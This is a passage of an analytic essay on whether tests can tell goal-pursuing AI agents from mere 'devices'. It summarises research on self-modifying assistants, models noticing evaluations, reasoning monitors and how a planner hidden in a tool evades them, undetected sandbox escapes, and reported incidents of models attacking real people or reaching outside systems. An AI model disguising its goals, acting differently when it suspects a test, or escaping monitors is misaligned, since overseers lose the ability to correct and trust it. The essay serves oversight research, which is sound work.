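A self-modifying system can also become harder to oversee when it isn't gaming anything. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, and health and financial records. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant first does ordinary tasks and may rewrite one part of itself (its operating instructions, memory procedures or tools) in response to feedback. Das and colleagues then switch off the rewriting and set tasks in which the assistant's new habits could lead it to do harm, for instance by passing private details to an employer. A paired assistant that never rewrites itself attempts the same tasks. Nobody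 attacks or manipulates either assistant.

The totals below combine three language models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

| Result | Self-modifying | Never modified |
|---|---|---|
| Safety failures, final tests | 316 of 720 | 0 of 720 |
| Safety failures, all tests tried | 1,105 of 3,435 | 833 of 3,435 |
| Tasks completed, final tests | 340 of 720 | 257 of 720 |

The first row exaggerates the difference. Das and colleagues searched for tests that the modified assistant would fail and the unmodified one would pass, so the zero largely reflects the search. The second row includes every test tried during the search, and the modified assistant failed 32% of them, compared with 24% for the unmodified one. Neither rate estimates failures in ordinary use, because these tests also came from a search for failures. But the gap is good evidence that self-modification made failures more common,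 at least under this kind of testing.

The assistant never saw its safety scores, so it can't have tailored its changes to them. One rewritten tool removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. This looks like careless generalisation from earlier tasks rather than disguise.

Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads Kimi K2.5's reasoning and blocks responses that seem likely to do harm. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about 90% of the harmful responses when the assistant had rewritten its instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% when the assistant had rewritten its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when a tool caused the harm. This matters for disguise because an overseer who read only a system's reasoning might also miss a planner stored in one of its tools.

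Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers on self-evolving agents and related systems. They note that a system that repeatedly keeps whichever updates worked locally may accumulate changes that are unsafe elsewhere. They present this as a possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety are necessarily opposed. They also found little evidence about what happens when a system resumes modifying itself after someone has evaluated or repaired it. A system that had temporarily become a mere device would return to its old program during that period.

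### Telling a test from ordinary use

The second ability, recognising a test, is easier to measure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, on tasks such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. Every task gave it a chance to sabotage the research. Another language model played the users and generated the outputs of the computer tools.

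Souly and colleagues measured awareness in two ways. In the first, they looked for unprompted remarks about a possible test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 made such remarks in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

In the second, they showed a model two transcripts, one from the simulation and one from real use of the coding assistant Claude Code at the institute, and asked which was more likely to be a test. When the simulated transcript covered an ordinary coding task, most models did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the models they compared did better when the simulated transcript covered a sabotage scenario.

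Souly and colleagues think models may recognize some tests from the tasks themselves. Few real users ask an assistant to change another model's attitude to its own survival, so such a request may look like a test even in a realistic setting. This problem may be smaller for an agency test, because it doesn't need a dramatic scenario. An overseer could apply it to a record of everyday work, where the models were worst at telling tests from real use.

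If a system could classify single episodes as tests or real use with at most 62% accuracy, Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that the probability of any action could differ between the two by at most 24 percentage points. This is a rough guide at best, because comparing two transcripts side by side is easier than judging one alone, and a model may pick up clues that its answers don't reveal.

### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

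A model may mention a possible test and still behave as it otherwise would. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. An overseer can learn something from an open refusal about what a model favours or avoids, so refusing openly is almost the opposite of disguise.

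In later tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of escaping notice or after some trigger.

Models have since come to suspect much more often that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises pre-deployment tests of recent models. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of episodes in one of the tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos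 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

That figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. If it also wondered about a test in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion wouldn't distinguish the two. The figure also doesn't show how suspicion affects the model's behaviour, and with only 4% of episodes free of suspicion, there is little to compare against.

There is better evidence that observation can change what a model writes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. That would affect an agency test based on actions only if the actions changed too.

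UK AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes. When it did try, it escaped undetected in 45% of attempts, or about 16% of all episodes. Earlier models had succeeded in fewer than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The researchers had asked the models to try to escape, and they used a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards, so the test measured ability rather than inclination.

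A security incident in July 2026 shows that a model's behaviour can be only loosely connected to its suspicion that it is being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A disguised system would behave better when it suspected a test, but Mythos 5 used the suspicion as an excuse to behave worse, and sometimes seemed willing to attack without that excuse.

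Newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of the evaluation. If awareness is the reason, this would be a case of models acting on a suspicion that they were being tested. To find out, researchers would have to change what a model believes about the test while keeping everything else the same.

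### Where a motive to look like a device could arise

These results apply only partly to hiding agency. They show that selection can defeat a detector and that models often suspect they are being tested. But to pass an agency test, a system's behaviour must also fit, to some degree, what the test measures. Redwood Research's list of abilities that help a model evade detection includes both noticing an evaluation and noticing what the monitor looks for. A model that recognised an agency test might not know that a short reactive rule would pass it.

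The systems in these studies also did nothing to look like mechanisms. If anything, the cheating models made their agency more obvious. When a setup error by UK AISI made a test unsolvable, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own computers. The agent description predicts that a system will work around obstacles in this way. *AI Deception* (2025) reviews policies that researchers deliberately train to mislead an observer about their goals, and even these pretend to have a different goal rather than no goal.

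Most of these systems have no evident reason to hide that they are agents. Companies sell them as agents, and customers want them to pursue goals. European law doesn't yet give them one either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act neither defines "agent" nor uses it as a legal category. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy and for implicit objectives, so a system couldn't escape the rules just by looking less like an agent.

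*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats a system's agency as the source of problems such as deception and resistance to shutdown, and calls for tools to measure and control it. If regulators restricted systems that scored high on such a measure, developers would have a motive to seek low scores. A developer who kept whichever version scored lowest would be selecting on a score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and might end up with a disguised agent that nobody had intended to make. Something similar could happen within a company that gave programs wider access if they were classed as devices.

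Researchers could study this by adding an agency test to a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine and keeping only the variants that passed. Those variants would still have to solve many different programming tasks, which no short reactive rule can do. If some passed anyway, the most likely reason would be a gap in the record or in the test's model of an agent, which would make them more like node 114 than the circling triangle.

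## What an overseer can conclude from a "device" verdict

Suppose a developer selects program variants with an agency test and gives the overseer a batch that all tested as "device". The number that are really agents depends on how common agents were before selection and how many of those agents disguise themselves, neither of which the test measures.

### A thousand systems

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems are agents and the other 800 are devices. Suppose also that the test is right about 95% of undisguised systems, and that it labels disguised agents "device" at the same 95% rate as real devices. Of the 800 real devices, it correctly labels 760 "device" and mislabels 40 "agent".

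| Agents in disguise | Agents among "device" verdicts | Agents among "agent" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 770 (1%) | 190 of 230 (83%) |
| One in ten | 28 of 788 (4%) | 172 of 212 (81%) |
| Half | 100 of 860 (12%) | 100 of 140 (71%) |
| All | 190 of 950 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

If every agent is disguised, the test treats agents and devices alike, so either verdict leaves the probability at its starting value of 20%.

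Moderate rates of disguise weaken the "device" verdict much more than the "agent" verdict. When half the agents disguise themselves, 90 of them move from the "agent" group to the "device" group. The number of agents in the "device" group rises from 10 to 100. The number in the "agent" group falls from 190 to 100, but they still outnumber the 40 devices misclassified as agents. This assumes that no devices are disguised as agents, which might be wrong if a company wanted to sell a simple program as something cleverer.

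A more accurate test would mostly improve the "agent" verdict, although the "device" verdict is less reliable. Suppose there are 200 agents, half of them disguised, and 800 devices. If the test were 99.9% accurate on undisguised systems, the "agent" verdict would be right 99% of the time, but 11% of the systems called "device" would still be agents. Repeating the test wouldn't fix this, because the 100 disguised agents would keep passing along with the devices.

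The overseer can't easily work out from the results what share of agents are disguised either. If half of 200 agents are disguised, the test returns 860 "device" verdicts, but it would return the same number if there were only 100 agents and none were disguised. The share may also depend on what the overseer does with the verdict, because agents have more reason to disguise themselves if a "device" verdict brings them more freedom.

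### What a low score leaves open

MacDermott and colleagues, who designed MEG, describe it as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. They caution that a lack of evidence isn't necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. If a system is steering a variable that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

They also concede that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores. For example, suppose a triangle's first move takes it either into a maze with a balloon or into a sealed room. If it enters the maze and makes 50 moves, each the single best one available, it scores 69 nats. A second triangle has the same policy on every square except the first, where it turns into the sealed room. Nothing it does there affects its chance of reaching the balloon, so it scores at most 1.4 nats, all from that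 one wrong turn. An overseer who saw only the second triangle would learn almost nothing about how it would behave in the maze.

High scores also need careful interpretation, since any system can be said to have the goal of following its own rule. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful.

### Better records

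A longer record exposes agents that pursue their goals openly, but a pretender that matches a device at every step stays hidden. The extra time may even help it recognize the test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, warns that a system may be able to switch its behavior reliably by combining weak clues that it is being tested. A clue that is right 57% of the time is nearly useless alone, but a majority vote among 100 independent clues of that quality would be right about 92% of the time.

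Unannounced tests give the system fewer clues that it is being tested, but they still give some. An overseer can do better by using records of everyday work, which leave no separate test for the system to recognise. To pass as a device, the system must then keep to its routine while it would otherwise be pursuing its goal. It can still wait for the recording to stop, so a "device" verdict covers only conditions in which the system is being recorded.

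Santos-Grueiro also tried to make models less able to use such clues, by training them so that a classifier can't easily tell from their internal activity whether they are in a test-like or a deployment-like situation. In experiments with two openly available models, this training could suppress behaviour that depended on the situation without measurably reducing usefulness. But in some runs the unwanted behaviour disappeared and then came back as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes situation-dependent behaviour harder to sustain but can't guarantee its removal. A system that can modify itself might also undo the training.

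A scoring model that allows a switch from "device" to "agent" solves a narrower problem by keeping a long mechanical routine from outweighing later evidence of a goal. Ordinary devices also change, for example when a sensor breaks or a manufacturer updates the software, so the overseer can check whether a goal describes the later behavior better than a new rule does.

### The rewriter and its history

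An overseer can also test the system together with whatever can rewrite it. The overseer can leave out anything that needs a person's approval to change the program, to avoid counting every tool with a human designer as an agent. For a coding agent that edits itself, the test should cover the language model that proposes the edits and the procedure that accepts them.

The part that rewrites the program may also behave mechanically during the test. Removing its permission to change the program would address that risk, but not the risk of a dormant goal already in the program.

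A system's modification history can distinguish cases that its behavioural record can't. A system that never had a goal and one that replaced its planner last week may now behave identically, but only the second has a replacement in its history. Suppose half the agents are in disguise, and 80% of the disguised agents rewrote themselves shortly before the test, compared with 2% of real devices and none of the open agents. Among the systems called "device", 83% of those with a recent rewrite would be agents, compared with 3% of those without one. The percentages are invented, but they show how a history could be more informative than a better test.

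A system's edit history can be incomplete or misleading. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the edit that defeated the detector came with a comment that made it look like routine tidying. Storing the history where the system can't write to it prevents later tampering, and the overseer can run old and new versions on the same inputs instead of trusting the comments. Neither precaution reveals a copy that the system made on another machine.

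### Looking inside

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a system's mechanism could have advantages over studying its behaviour. If researchers could reconstruct the algorithm a neural network has learned, they might identify the network's goals and predict how it would act in new circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues add that this research was still at an early stage in 2024.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* distinguishes systems that react without memory, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own past activity. Under its condition, only the last kind could be agents, though not all of them would be. This is a poor filter for an overseer, because a program with the fixed rule "circle until nobody is watching, then head for the balloon" would fail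 the condition even though it is the kind of program the overseer wants to find.

In their February 2026 study, Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that picked up useless keys, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

The behavioural half of the study compared the model's moves with optimal ones. All its moves were optimal on open floors, but only 67% were in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

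For the other half, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity and trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from it. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but were much worse at locating walls. The model's moves were optimal on these reconstructed grids 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this to suggest that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. That is plausible, but some of the matches must have happened by chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good.

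Another probe used the model's activity to predict its next moves. Using activity from after the model had reasoned about the task, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activity contained some information about a plan, though the probe couldn't recover most of the longer plan.

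The evidence is weakest on causation. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect.

The model in this study had no reason to hide its goal, and the researchers knew what the goal was. An overseer examining a system suspected of disguise would have neither advantage, but the method still suggests a useful sign. Circling doesn't require tracking the balloons, so if a circling triangle's internal activity tracked their positions, the overseer would have reason to investigate.

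### When the system can change its insides too

A system that can rewrite itself might also rewrite whatever the overseer inspects. This objection is serious, but how much it matters depends on what the system can change. Coding agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine leave their language model unchanged, so they can't directly alter the model's internal activity, but they could still hide a planner in one of their tools.

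A system with access to its own weights could do more to disguise itself. But unless it gives up its goal permanently, it has to store the information it needs to pursue that goal somewhere it can read but the overseer can't.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that training suppresses outward behaviour more easily than internal signals. Santos-Grueiro's experiments partly support this. One set of models had learned to write insecure code when a trigger was present. The new training stopped the insecure code, but a classifier could still identify the situation from the models' internal activity. In other experiments, including one on models that agree too readily with the user, the internal signal collapsed along with the behaviour. Even then, Santos-Grueiro warns, the classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information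 has gone.

If training can make a signal unreadable to one kind of classifier, a system that knew which classifier the overseer used might make its goal unreadable in the same way. The overseer would do better to use several methods that the system can't predict.

Inspecting a system's internals can be worthwhile even if the inspection often fails. Suppose half the agents are in disguise, and inspection catches 60% of the agents that the behavioural test missed while wrongly flagging 5% of devices. The share of agents among the systems that pass then falls from 12% with the behavioural test alone to 5% with both tests. If disguised agents can alter their internals so that inspection catches only 20% of them, the share falls only to 10%.

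### Who can look inside

An overseer outside the company that built a system often sees only the system's outputs. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get at least a model's raw reasoning, its internal activations, permission to train it further, and versions with weaker safeguards. It also wants them to have an equivalent of any tool the company has for making the model less aware of tests.

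In one experiment it cites, Apollo Research and OpenAI used such access to edit the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed remarks about a possible test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is much better evidence that suspicion affects behaviour than a count of how often models mention tests, and it could not have come from outputs alone. Apollo Research has an interest in the matter, since its work is evaluating models.

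Some evaluators now have part of what it asked for. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), the company has started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Withholding the architecture could hamper a search for hidden goals, because a network's activity is harder to interpret without knowing how the network is built.

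OpenAI announced more limited arrangements with four groups on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
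| Goodfire | The internals of models, including during training |

Goodfire's task is the closest to a search for hidden goals, but according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see raw reasoning for six weeks, but that this isn't comparable to employee-level access and they can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to say publicly what limited its work.

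Those limits may be significant. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, are concerned that Apollo Research may be unable to reach a definite finding. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies to its critics that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

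Even generous access doesn't guarantee understanding. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. They had far too much material to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or left out key details.

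An overseer who wanted to check a "device" verdict would need similar access, although none of these evaluators is testing whether a model is an agent.

### Decisions the verdict can support

The acceptable chance that a system is an agent depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that giving a real device more freedom gains one unit, and giving an agent the same freedom loses only five, because the overseer can notice the problem and reverse the decision. Granting the freedom is then worthwhile if the chance of an agent is below 17%. In the example of the thousand systems, a "device" verdict meets that threshold until almost four in five agents disguise themselves.

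If the mistake is hard to reverse and loses 50 units, the chance of making it must be below 2%. A "device" verdict meets that standard if no agents are disguised, but not if about 3% or more are. An overseer would need very good evidence to be confident that the share of disguised agents is that low, and the test can't supply it.

An overseer can reasonably use a "device" verdict to help decide which systems to inspect first, predict a system's behaviour in familiar conditions, and judge whether to grant a small permission that is easy to withdraw. The verdict can count for more if the system couldn't have known about the test or had nothing to gain from the result. On its own, it can't justify ending monitoring, exempting a system from rules for agents, or giving it control that nobody could take back. An "agent" verdict is a sound reason to look more closely even when disguise is common,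 though it doesn't show that the system's goal is harmful.

Some of an overseer's decisions depend on how a system behaves rather than on whether it is a device. A simple reactive rule controlling a power station can do great damage without pursuing any goal, so an overseer deciding whether to connect it would have to test what the rule does when a sensor fails.
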